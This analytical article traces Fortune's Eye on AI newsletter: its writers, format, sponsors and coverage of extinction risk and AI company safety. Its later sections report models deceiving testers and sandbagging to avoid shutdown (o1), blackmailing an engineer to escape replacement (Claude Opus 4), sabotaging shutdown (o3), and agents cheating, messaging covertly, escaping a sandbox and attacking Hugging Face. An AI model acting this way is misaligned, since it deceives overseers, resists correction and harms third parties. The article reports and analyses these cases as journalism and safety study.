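# Fortune's Eye on AI newsletter: its format, its writers and its coverage of AI safety

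## Origins, format and writers

Eye on AI is the artificial intelligence newsletter of Fortune, the US business magazine. Fortune emails it free, now twice a week, and posts each edition on its website. An edition opens with a signed lead essay, in which the writer reports on or argues about one subject. Short news items follow on other companies, research and sometimes hiring. Jonathan Vanian, then a technology reporter at Fortune, started the newsletter in March 2019. Jeremy Kahn, now the magazine's AI editor, became its main writer.

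Fortune's *Eye on AI* is written for people who work in business. The description at the top of its online archive begins with "how AI is rapidly transforming business", then lists the companies that build the technology, the Fortune 500 (the magazine's ranking of the largest US companies), and finally the wider economy and society. It does not mention safety or regulation.

Early descriptions of the newsletter gave business less prominence. Kahn (2019) introduced it in *A.I. Is Everywhere* as a weekly on "developments in artificial intelligence and machine learning". By February 2021, Kahn (2021) described it in *Can A.I. bring back the three-martini lunch?* as a weekly "covering artificial intelligence and business". Kahn (2026) calls it, in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*, a "biweekly newsletter on how AI is shaping the future of business", where biweekly means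 twice a week. These descriptions are marketing copy, so they are better evidence of the audience Fortune wants than of what the writers cover.

### The first issue and a recent one

Vanian wrote the first issue of Eye on AI, dated 26 March 2019, though Kahn has written so much of the newsletter that a reader could easily take him for its founder. In *Eye on A.I.*, Vanian (2019) called himself its "curator" and promised to show readers where the technology "excels and where it fails". He also said he would explain machine learning, deep learning and neural networks, and asked readers what about AI kept them up at night.

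Vanian's lead essay came from MARS, the invitation-only conference that Amazon's Jeff Bezos holds in Palm Springs. He found the more than 200 scientists and technologists there hopeful but puzzled by the technology's recent failures. As an example, he cited facial recognition that works better on lighter skin because its training data included too few people from some ethnic groups.

Set beside Kahn's issue of 8 September 2026, the plan of that first issue is still easy to recognize.

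| Part | 26 March 2019 | 8 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of contents | none | six lines |
| Lead essay | about 500 words | about 1,700 words |
| AI in the News | five items | four items |
| Cutting Through the Hype | two items | gone |
| Eye on AI Talent | three job moves | gone |
| Eye on AI Research | three papers, a paragraph each | one paper, three paragraphs |
| Fortune on AI (links to other Fortune articles) | seven links | five links |
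| AI Calendar | none | five events |
| Brain Food (a closing item to think over) | one item, on copyright | one item, on public opinion |

The newsletter still covers job news, though no longer under its own heading. One of the four news items in 2026 is about three lobbyists whom OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just hired. The newsletter has also dropped "Cutting Through the Hype", its sceptical section, which in 2019 was about products that did not work well enough. Vanian used it to warn that companies needed basic data tools before machine learning, and to pass on a trade publication's view that chatbots could answer only the simplest questions.

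By 2026 much of the unease was about systems that work very well. In his lead essay, Kahn tells how up to 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. He then goes through a mathematician's complaint about how OpenAI reached the result. He also calls the company's race against its rival Anthropic "ridiculous".

The research section has changed in the same way. Vanian covered three papers, on airline revenue, cellular antennas and parking lots. Kahn covered one, in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents about 70 hard math problems and forbade them to cheat. About 9% cheated anyway, some others copied them, and 24% refused and tried to raise the alarm.

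Two issues are a small basis for comparison, and the second was not typical, since Kahn apologized to readers for the length of its essay. The web version of that issue also carries a correction and a clarification dated the next day, so it differs slightly from what subscribers first received.

### Who wrote it, and how often

Most of the dates come from bylines, with some gaps. The newsletter's own archive goes back only to 21 January 2020, with an issue by Kahn. The 2019 dates come from a different list on the same site, Fortune's *Brainstorm A.I.*, where Vanian has the byline on every August issue. Kahn has the sole byline on 3 September 2019, for an essay on negotiation, and shares one with Vanian two weeks later.

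Vanian covered business technology, cybersecurity and data privacy as well as AI, according to Fortune's *Jonathan Vanian* page, which now describes him as a former reporter. Kahn had a longer history with the magazine. He worked there from 1997 to 2004, according to Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn* page, and was later managing editor of the New Republic, a political magazine. He reported from New Delhi between 2007 and 2011, spent eight years at Bloomberg, and rejoined Fortune in 2019. He works from London and wrote the book *Mastering AI* (2024).

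Kahn soon wrote most of the issues. Fortune's *Eye on AI* archive lists fifteen between September 2020 and early March 2021, and he signed thirteen of them alone and two with Vanian. This slightly understates Vanian's part, because the archive omits his February 2021 piece "Using A.I. can be risky business", which appears in Fortune's *Brainstorm A.I.* list. The two continued to share the work through 2021 and into 2022, and Vanian's last listed issue is dated 24 May 2022. After that Kahn wrote nearly every issue, with colleagues such as David Meyer, Grady McGregor and Alexei Oreskovic filling in during August and October 2022.

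The newsletter was still a Tuesday weekly then, but Fortune had begun to add an extra issue near the end of the month. One extra issue, on 27 January 2022, covered OpenAI's progress on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Others appeared at the end of May, June and July, and in August and September.

By March 2024 the second issue had become weekly, and Sage Lazzaro wrote it. Fortune's archive lists Lazzaro as the writer of all fifteen Thursday issues from 14 March to 20 June. Kahn still wrote most Tuesday issues. Sharon Goldman first appears on 16 April 2024, as an occasional Tuesday writer. Lazzaro's last listed issue is dated 3 April 2025. Goldman wrote every Thursday issue from the following week until the end of May, as well as one Tuesday issue, on 27 May. The essays ranged from OpenAI's corporate structure to Goldman's attempts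 to shop with ChatGPT.

Beatrice Nolan, whom Fortune describes as a senior AI reporter, had joined the rotation by 23 September 2025, and three writers shared the Tuesday and Thursday issues for the rest of that year. The writers had no fixed days in early summer 2026, when Kahn and Nolan each wrote on both days and Goldman wrote the 4 June issue. Fortune's list for August to October 2026 shows a clearer pattern. Kahn wrote six of the seven Tuesday issues, and Nolan wrote six of the eight Thursday issues, including *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026). Emily Forlini, a newcomer, wrote the other three issues, and Goldman wrote none.

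### The video series, the sponsor and the conferences

In July 2026, Fortune launched a companion to the newsletter called Fortune AI Weekly, a video series in which Kahn and Nolan discuss the week's AI stories and, as Fortune puts it, "why they matter to the business world". The first episode, Fortune's *Anthropic's Fable is back. But U.S. AI policy is still a mess* (2026), is dated 7 July. It took its title and main subject from Kahn's lead essay of five days earlier, *Fable and Mythos are back* (2026). The US government had just lifted export controls on Fable, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Two more July episodes covered misbehaving models. The first episode ran for under twenty minutes, but by November episodes ran for more than forty and included guests such as the co-chief executive of the software company Celonis.

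Since at least July 2026, the newsletter's archive page has carried a "Presented By" label with a sponsor's logo. The newsletter has an older and closer tie to Fortune's own conferences. Vanian's *Introducing Fortune's New Brainstorm A.I. Conference* (2019), published eight weeks after the launch, was a lead essay about the magazine's new event on AI in business. On 5 October, Fortune (2021) ran another issue about why readers should attend. Later issues reported what speakers said at Brainstorm AI in London (2024 and 2025), Singapore and San Francisco. Three of the five events in the calendar of the 8 September 2026 issue are Fortune's, each with a link to apply.

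Kahn co-chairs the Brainstorm AI conferences, according to SXSW London's *Jeremy Kahn* page. The newsletter often covers companies that take part in them. In 2021 the consulting firm Accenture was the presenting partner, and Fortune named Intel and Salesforce.org, the charitable arm of the software company Salesforce, as partners. The 2023 program included executives from Qualcomm, GitHub, Pfizer and Salesforce's AI business. In October 2025 Kahn wrote a lead essay about Salesforce's changes to its AI agent product.

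The possible conflict is that a journalist who needs a company's chief executive on stage in December has a reason to go easy on that company in September, and a publisher has a similar reason to go easy on a sponsor. The overlap alone is not evidence that anyone did so, and at least one case is evidence against it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, spoke at a Fortune forum in Kuala Lumpur in 2025. Kahn's issue of 3 June carried a photograph of Kwon on that stage beneath a headline saying that OpenAI was not supporting national AI projects "out of the kindness of its heart".

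### A count of headlines

Headlines give a rough estimate of how much of the newsletter covers AI safety. The count below uses five pages of the archive, each with fourteen or fifteen consecutive entries, and a sixth page from late 2026.

A headline counts if its own words name any of the following:

- the safety, security or dangers of AI, including extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI could lead to the death of all humans
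- a model that behaves badly
- control over an AI company
- laws, policy or other rules for AI

Headlines that only brush against one of these go in a separate column.

| Dates of the issues | Headlines | Clear cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2020 to 9 March 2021 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 May to 25 June 2024 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 February to 10 April 2025 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 April to 3 June 2025 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
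| 19 May to 2 July 2026 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 August to 1 October 2026 | 15 | 8 | 1 |

Of the 74 headlines on the first five pages, 15 are clear cases, or about one in five. Including the doubtful ones brings the total to 22, a little under a third. The doubtful ones include an audit of the hiring company HireVue's algorithms (2021), limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China (2025) and proposals for public ownership of AI (2026). Most of the remaining headlines are about products, investment and whether AI pays.

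The figures do not climb steadily. Spring 2024 has twice as many clear cases as early summer 2026, and the two consecutive runs from 2025 go from one to five. Every page except the first covers only about seven weeks, so a single story can change the number a lot. OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business accounts for two of the five cases in the later 2025 run. The choice of writer explains little. Lazzaro wrote five of the six clear cases in 2024, but only one of Lazzaro's seven issues in the early 2025 run is a clear case. The high figure for late 2026 followed a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic went out of control, and several headlines refer to those incidents. News seems to be the main cause of the changes, though six short runs are too few to prove it.

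Scoring issues by their headlines also misses relevant coverage. The Navier–Stokes issue scores zero, although its research item is about agents that cheat and one of its links leads to a story about OpenAI agents that secretly used a German wiki as a message board. Kahn's issue of 26 May 2026 on the Pope's AI encyclical also scores zero, although Fortune's web address for it contains "ai-regulation". The archive has gaps, such as the missing Vanian piece, and Fortune sometimes gives one essay two headlines. One headline for the issue of 2 July 2026 includes both Fable and Mythos, and the other includes only Fable. Most importantly, an essay can play down the danger named in its headline, so finding out what the writers think of the risks requires reading the essays.

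## How the newsletter has treated extinction risk

In May 2023, Kahn wrote that he was not sure who was right about the danger of human extinction from AI. By July 2024, he was calling the chance "remote" and ranking it below the harms AI was already causing. His 2026 writing shows more alarm about the technology's pace, but it is less clear that his view of extinction risk has changed.

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the newsletter ran an essay about killer robots that did not raise extinction. *Is it too early to worry about killer robots?* (Oreskovic, 2022) discussed six robotics companies that had promised not to arm their machines. Someone, apparently in Russia, had strapped an automatic rifle to a four-legged robot much like one from Boston Dynamics, which had signed the promise. The dangers it describes come from people who misuse machines or build them to do harm,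 and it mentions "armies of Terminators" only as a joke. The essay is only a rough baseline for coverage before ChatGPT, because it was a single piece by a stand-in and Fortune had already run an issue on OpenAI's alignment work that January.

### May 2023: "I am not sure who is right here"

*Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (Kahn, 2023), a special edition published on 26 May 2023, was devoted to extreme risks. Kahn started with the objections. Many experts thought the danger too remote to consider. Some suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful and to distract regulators from existing harms. Kahn agreed that existing harms, such as bias, the use of data without consent and badly paid data labeling, were "numerous and serious".

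He then reported why the fear was becoming harder to ignore. About half of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, possibly including extinction, above 10%, while a quarter put it at zero. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google, thought people might accidentally build dangerous superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, within two decades. Students had picketed a London talk by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The survey shows that experts disagreed widely, but it is limited evidence about extinction because an outcome can be extremely bad without killing everyone.

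The company step in the headline was a paper published the day before by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several nonprofits. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind was the lead author. The researchers proposed that developers assess a model's risks during training and share the results with regulators, other labs and scientists. Outside experts would test the model before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards, with an incident-reporting system like the one for side effects of medicines. The researchers also wanted developers to test models isolated from wider networks and to have a quick way to shut them down.

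They named nine dangerous capabilities to test for, and Kahn commented on how close some of them were:

- **Basically here already:** carrying out cyberattacks, and deceiving people
- **Beginning to appear:** persuading and manipulating people, and long-term planning
- **No verdict from Kahn:** political strategy, gaining access to weapons, building other AI systems, self-replication, and situational awareness, which could include knowing when a test is under way

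The headline phrase "getting serious" was generous, because a proposal by researchers does not bind their employers. Kahn found the details less interesting than the fact that rival labs had cooperated, and he wondered how long they would keep doing so without government backing.

Kahn's own argument was that if the chance of extinction is "nonzero", at least a few smart people should work on preventing it. That is hard to dispute, because a few researchers cost very little, but it doesn't establish how many would be enough or whether companies should stop building. Near the end of the essay, he went much further, writing that "the most sensible thing might be" for companies to do as the protesters asked and give up on more powerful systems until they understood how to control them. Stopping would cost far more than a few salaries, so a case for it needs some idea of how likely the disaster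 is, which Kahn did not offer.

### The sceptics of 2023

Four days later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The most sceptical response at Fortune was David Meyer's column *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, which ran in Data Sheet, the magazine's daily technology newsletter, rather than Eye on AI. Meyer's April issue of Eye on AI had been about the proposed six-month moratorium. On the day of the statement, Kahn's lead essay was about Nvidia's trillion-dollar valuation.

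About two months earlier, Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and others had signed an open letter demanding the moratorium, a pause in work on the next generation of AI systems. Altman had criticized that letter, but he signed the new statement, as did Hinton and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Meyer thought the statement's vagueness had helped attract the executives, because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. He wrote of the extinction risk, "Maybe it does [exist], though I remain skeptical." He worried more that AI would gradually damage society as social media had, and that a moral panic would lead to bad policy.

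Meyer's point about self-interest fits Altman better than it fits Hinton, who had left his job at Google, or the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer he signed because he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier. In any case, an executive's reasons for signing are weak evidence of whether the danger is real.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more technical case two weeks later, at a press event in Paris. Kahn, in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reported three main reasons for LeCun's confidence:

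- People will not stumble into building a superintelligence that escapes their control, because they "are not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments.
- Asking about AI safety in 2023 was like asking about the safety of the turbojet in 1930, before anyone had invented it. Jet engines sounded frightening too, and careful engineering made them extremely reliable.
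- People were imagining future superintelligence as a bigger version of today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. LeCun agreed that those models were unsafe, but he expected developers to abandon them almost completely within a few years.

Kahn found it "bracing" to hear these views and called the prediction about language models bold, but he did not assess the arguments about sandboxes or jet engines. He did point out LeCun's possible interest in accusing companies that favored licensing of trying to hold back open-source competitors, and thought it "probably no coincidence" that Meta gave many of its own models away.

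Kahn was harder on the investor Marc Andreessen, who had just published a 7,000-word attack on people who feared extinction. Andreessen divided them into "Baptists", who sincerely believed in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stood to profit from regulation. Kahn thought the comparison worth considering but accused Andreessen of using straw men and of being too relaxed about AI's existing flaws. Neither criticism was a defense of the extinction argument.

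LeCun's reasons have held up badly. His sandbox argument requires that developers test their systems and that the sandboxes hold. Forlini (2026) recalls in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox in 2026 and hacked the website Hugging Face. The incident was far from extinction, but it weakens LeCun's claim that sandboxes are a reason not to worry.

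The leading companies also still build on large language models, more than three years after LeCun predicted their decline. This hurts his case more than an ordinary wrong forecast would, because his reassurance depended on these models going away. He had said that they were not controllable and that users might be able to get around any guardrails easily.

The turbojet comparison has a different weakness. Engineers can investigate a failed engine and build a better one, but the people LeCun was answering fear an AI failure that nobody would survive to investigate.

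### July 2024: superintelligence or useful software

A year later Kahn returned to superintelligence, this time to consider when it would come. In *A former OpenAI researcher sees a clear path to AGI this decade*, Kahn (2024) described "Situational Awareness", a 164-page essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a single model that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had since started an investment fund focused on AGI. Kahn noted that the essay would be easy to dismiss as marketing for the fund, but examined its argument.

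Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In Kahn's summary, "effective compute", which combines larger models with more efficient ones, grows by half an order of magnitude a year. That is about threefold each year and a hundredfold over four years. Aschenbrenner then adds "unhobbling", methods that get more out of an existing model, such as training it on human feedback or letting it use a calculator. He expects a total gain of at least five orders of magnitude by 2027, enough for AGI and beyond.

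Kahn wrote that five orders of magnitude is 10,000 times, but it is 100,000 times. More puzzlingly, four years of growth at the rate he gives provide only two of the five orders, which leaves three for unhobbling. Either Aschenbrenner's forecast depends mostly on unhobbling, the hardest part to measure, or Kahn left out some of the growth.

The critics in the issue doubted that unhobbling could do so much. The AI researcher Gary Marcus and LeCun both thought that language models were unreliable because of their basic design, and that making them bigger or adding clever features would not fix this. Bill Gates expected "two more turns of the crank" from building bigger models before the data ran out. After that, he thought, AI would need metacognition, the ability to reason about its own thinking. Marcus asked why anyone should pay for those bigger models if they would not lead to AGI.

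Kahn answered that language models were "useful-ish" for business and that more investment might make them fully useful. He also pointed out that nobody knew how to build metacognition. He argued that most people want software that works, and that they want "AI factotums, not human facsimiles."

Kahn gave no evidence for his claim about what most people want, though it is plausible for a business audience. It does little to settle the argument about AGI, because customers do not decide what AI labs try to build, and Kahn himself wrote that AI scientists "remain fixated" on superintelligence. He hoped larger models would be more reliable, but they were also part of Aschenbrenner's route to AGI, so companies that only wanted a better assistant would help pay for the attempt to build AGI. Kahn did not discuss what a superintelligent system might do to people.

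### Where extinction comes in *Mastering AI*

He took up that question briefly a week later. Kahn (2024), in *AI could deliver us a superpowered future*, introduced his book *Mastering AI*, for which he had interviewed Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, among others. The issue was partly an advertisement, but it is also a compact statement of his views. He listed the dangers in this order:

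1. Weaker memory, critical thinking and writing
2. Weaker social skills and relationships
3. Lower wages, more corporate power and greater inequality
4. More fraud, cybercrime and misinformation
5. Less trust in society and a weaker democracy
6. Worse tensions between countries, particularly the US and China
7. A superintelligent system that threatens humanity's existence

Kahn separated the last risk from the first six, which he did not say were in order of importance. He wrote that those six came with AI that already existed, while the chance of an existential threat was "remote—but not completely nonexistent". He thought some effort to remove it would be wise, as long as that effort did not crowd out work on more immediate problems.

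His most important remedy was to keep human judgment and empathy at the center of serious decisions, for example in policing, war, lending and welfare. He also wanted developers to design AI to assist workers. To encourage this, he suggested a targeted tax on robots and tests of how well people perform with AI. He called for careful design and vigilant regulation more generally, but none of his specific proposals deals with how to control a system more intelligent than people.

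Kahn's argument therefore depends mostly on the word "remote," and he gave no reason in the issue for choosing it. Fourteen months earlier he had cited a survey in which half the researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. He may have had good reasons to side with the more optimistic half. But a small chance of human extinction can matter more than a large chance of a lesser harm, so which should come first depends on how small the chance is and how much anyone can do about it. His warning about crowding out also assumes that the two kinds of work compete. They partly overlap, since cyberattacks and deception, two of the nine capabilities in the 2023 paper, are also on his list of immediate dangers.

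### Kahn's view in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei published a 20,000-word warning about AI that covered biological weapons, loss of human control, unemployment and the concentration of power. Kahn (2026) reviewed it outside the newsletter, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. He pointed out that Amodei had been giving these warnings for years, and found some of the proposed remedies more newsworthy. The ones he described were about jobs and wealth, such as higher taxes and finding new roles for workers.

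He called the essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, because Anthropic's safety work had also made its models more attractive to businesses. He did not think Amodei was insincere. To judge how far to trust Amodei's predictions, he checked an earlier one, that AI would soon write up to 90% of software code. It had proved largely true at Anthropic, but the figure at most other businesses was 20% to 40%. This is a sensible test of how well Amodei predicts the speed of AI's spread, but it has little bearing on whether AI might escape control.

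That September, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. The post had more than 150 million views within two days. In a commentary piece separate from Eye on AI, Forlini complained that Coxon offered no proof and nothing specific for regulators to act on. The complaint is fair when applied to his claim that the companies were behaving irresponsibly, but less fair when applied to his forecast, because nobody can document a disaster that has not happened.

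Forlini had discussed with Kahn why the post spread so widely. One explanation was that the Hugging Face attack had given the public a concrete example of AI going out of control. A few days later, Kahn devoted an issue, *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026), to the spread of such fears. Explaining or reporting these fears does not show that he shares them. His support for regulation does not show a change of mind either. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) had argued in August that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules, but Kahn had already wanted vigilant regulation in 2024.

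By then some experts were putting the risk well above "remote". Anthropic's head of alignment agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Forlini. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Respondents to an MIT survey of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe before 2030 above 10% in 18 of 24 risk categories, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. That survey is less relevant to extinction because a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

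Kahn did change his mind about the pace of AI. In July 2024 he suggested worrying less about whether AGI would arrive this decade "or even ever". In his November 2026 magazine article, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), he considered the claim by Musk, Altman and others that AI had begun to drive change faster than people can keep up. He wrote that whether to call this the singularity was a matter of interpretation, but that the "extraordinary acceleration of change" was "not up for debate". One of his examples was OpenAI's October release of 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, which addressed more than 370 outstanding problems.

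Kahn also described "an unnerving sense of vertigo", a feeling that AI was moving too fast for people to control or understand. His tone was darker than in 2024, but a person can fear losing control of AI and still expect the result to be crime or economic damage rather than the death of everyone. Kahn did not say in this remark whether he still considered the risk of extinction "remote".

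## Company safety promises and misbehaving models

Kahn has been much firmer about how AI companies behave than about whether AI could kill everyone. In May 2023 he was still somewhat encouraged that rival labs were working together on safety. By the end of 2024 he thought they were doing too little, and he based his argument largely on their documents because outsiders could see little else.

### December 2024: poor grades

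*Top AI labs aren't doing enough to ensure AI is safe* (Kahn, 2024) opened with o1, a model that OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Apollo Research, an outside firm that tested it for OpenAI, found that o1 would deceive people when researchers told it to pursue a goal above everything else. It manipulated data and then lied about it. In one case it got math questions wrong on purpose after learning that researchers would shut it down if it proved too capable. It sometimes tried to disable the monitoring, and it made copies of itself to avoid a shutdown. The extreme instruction explains part of this, though o1 sometimes deceived people without it. Kahn gave no figures for how often any of this happened, which makes the findings hard to weigh.

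He was more worried about the testing. AI companies usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its risks and the results of safety tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former startup founder who writes about AI safety, had pointed out that o1's card did not reflect the released version. OpenAI had kept improving the model during the tests without updating the card. The card also left out the results of tests by the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes.

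The closest thing to a company reply in the issue is a social media post by "Roon", a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff. Roon wrote that a 100-page safety report takes so long that it has to be done alongside further training, and promised that any "significantly more capable" version would go through the tests. Kahn objected that outsiders could not check this. The promise also lets OpenAI decide which improvements are significant. Kahn contrasted this with medicine, where a US drug company needs the regulator's approval even to change the color of a pill.

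The issue's table of contents lists this as "deception about AI safety testing", which is too strong, because Kahn himself reports that OpenAI had admitted the mismatch.

He then discussed the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), in which seven experts graded six companies on safety. The panel included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2024 |
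|---|---|
| Anthropic | C |
| OpenAI | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ |
| Zhipu AI | D |
| xAI | D– |
| Meta | F |

According to Kahn, Meta got an F largely because it publishes its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. The grade therefore reflects a dispute about open models as much as the quality of Meta's testing. TIME reported a finding that is more damaging because it covers all six companies. The panel considered every company's strategy inadequate for keeping a future AI that rivals human intelligence safe and under control.

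Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, told Kahn that a sandwich shop had to meet more legal safety standards than an AI company. He planned to repeat the grading every six months and hoped that companies would compete for the best marks. Kahn concluded, "I guess we all have to place our hope in Tegmark's hope."

A year later, the competition had achieved little. Anthropic and one other company received the top grade, a C-plus (Lee, 2025, *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts*). Meta and xAI were still near the bottom, now with the Chinese company DeepSeek (Kulp, 2025, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*).

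### April 2025: "short shrift"

By April 2025 the companies' own forecasts had given Kahn another argument. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AGI by 2027, as did the forecasters behind a much-discussed scenario called AI 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it would take five to ten years, while Sam Altman avoided naming a year. Kahn (2025), in *AI industry ‘timelines’ to human-like AGI are getting shorter*, reasoned that safety should matter more if AGI is close. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, had drawn the same conclusion and wanted mandatory testing by outside organizations before release. Kahn thought many companies were going the other way, and gave four examples:

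- Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government in 2023 and at international summits.
- OpenAI had released its Deep Research model without a system card and published one only months later.
- OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing, in some cases from weeks or months to a few days, according to the Financial Times.
- Meta had published a card for its Llama 4 models that safety experts criticized for its lack of detail about risks.

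Only the Financial Times story is about the testing itself. The other examples concern what companies published and when, and a company can test a model thoroughly but publish late. A Google DeepMind spokesperson defended the company along these lines, telling Fortune (2025) that Gemini had gone through pre-release testing, including "assurance evaluations". Kahn co-wrote that story but left the reply out of the newsletter. But private testing does not fulfill the promise Google made in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose what its models could and could not do and to be open about its risk assessments.

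Kahn called the situation a market failure, in which companies pursuing their own commercial interests were harming everyone else. The labs saw safety testing as a delay and raced harder as AGI seemed closer. A government would normally step in, but the US wanted to reach AGI before China. Altman, who had once told Congress that he supported regulation, now thought that companies could regulate themselves. Kahn considered a treaty with China unlikely. He thought President Trump might change course after AI-related job losses or a run of "damaging, but not catastrophic" disasters. Otherwise, he could only hope that the forecasts were wrong.

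This argument is the strongest part of the issue, because it holds even if everyone at the labs is careful and honest. But it assumes that safety work costs a company money without bringing any in. Kahn later wrote that Anthropic's safety work had helped it win business customers, so the incentive to cut corners is probably weaker for some companies than for others.

Another possible safeguard was the nonprofit control that OpenAI was trying to end in spring 2025. Goldman's issue of 17 April was about prominent advisers OpenAI had recruited for the nonprofit. According to its headline in Fortune's archive, they arrived "right when" the company needed support for its plan. By 6 May OpenAI had retreated, and Alexei Oreskovic's headline that day was about the "new questions" this raised. Both headlines are sceptical of the company, but they treat the dispute as one about corporate control and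 don't mention safety. Kahn's issue of 15 April linked to a story by Goldman about 12 former OpenAI employees who wanted to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

### May 2025: a blackmail test

Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, the model worked inside a company and could read the company's email. It learned that a newer AI system was about to replace it, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. After testers prompted the model to think about the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer shut it down.

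For this highly artificial test, Anthropic invented the company, the engineer and the affair, and designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone. The result is evidence that the model could blackmail someone under that kind of pressure, but it is a poor guide to how often a model would do so in a real office. Press headlines were less careful, using phrases such as "will scheme" and "resorted to blackmail". People on social media also attacked Anthropic over the model's "ratting behavior", because in another test it had alerted the authorities to unethical use.

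Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, defended Anthropic for publishing the results and noted that the company had released the model under stricter safety protocols than any before it. Goldman feared that the backlash would teach other companies to stay quiet. OpenAI had already released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had come weeks late, and an expert on AI governance called it "meager". But both cases came before the backlash, so these companies evidently had other reasons to hold back. Goldman also dated Google's card to March, which cannot be right if Kahn and a colleague reported in April that it was missing.

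Goldman concluded that companies should disclose such results and that they, researchers and the media should help the public understand them, but wrote that "so far, no one seems to have figured out how to do both." The newsletter issue shows the difficulty. Goldman explained the blackmail scenario well but said only that the blackmail happened "frequently". Goldman also repeated a claim by the research firm Palisade that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, but said almost nothing about how the test worked.

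Goldman also quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought system cards were for people like himself, a small minority who follow the technology closely. Serving those readers is a good reason to publish technical detail, but it is a different reason from the one in the headline, the public's right to know.

### September 2026: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity exam escaped from their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission, and some 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realize that its agents were responsible.

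OpenAI published its account on 26 August, alongside a report by outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. Six days later, *OpenAI's reports into its agents' attack on Hugging Face holds lessons* (Kahn, 2026) listed the limits OpenAI had placed on those investigators. Kahn cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash inquiry in this way. Kahn considered it "imperative" to have a regulator that could investigate such incidents and force AI companies to hand over evidence. AI executives clashed publicly over regulation that month.

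His list mostly matches the report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but several items need qualifying.

| Kahn's account | The investigators' account |
|---|---|
| They had only six days at OpenAI's offices. | The plan was for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data. |
| OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face. | This is broadly right. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. |
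| They had no access to the internal model that led the attack. | This is right, but OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. |
| OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the logs. | They had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' message-board activity. Resets of the agents' virtual computers caused some of the gaps. |
| Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many agents stopped, probably because OpenAI had ended their tests. | They did not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. |

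Hugging Face also did some of this work itself, locking out the remaining agents on 13 July, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

Kahn was right about the agents' motive, which earlier accounts had got wrong. In August the Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the exam's answers. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked because they expected it to check their methods and fail them, though OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods.

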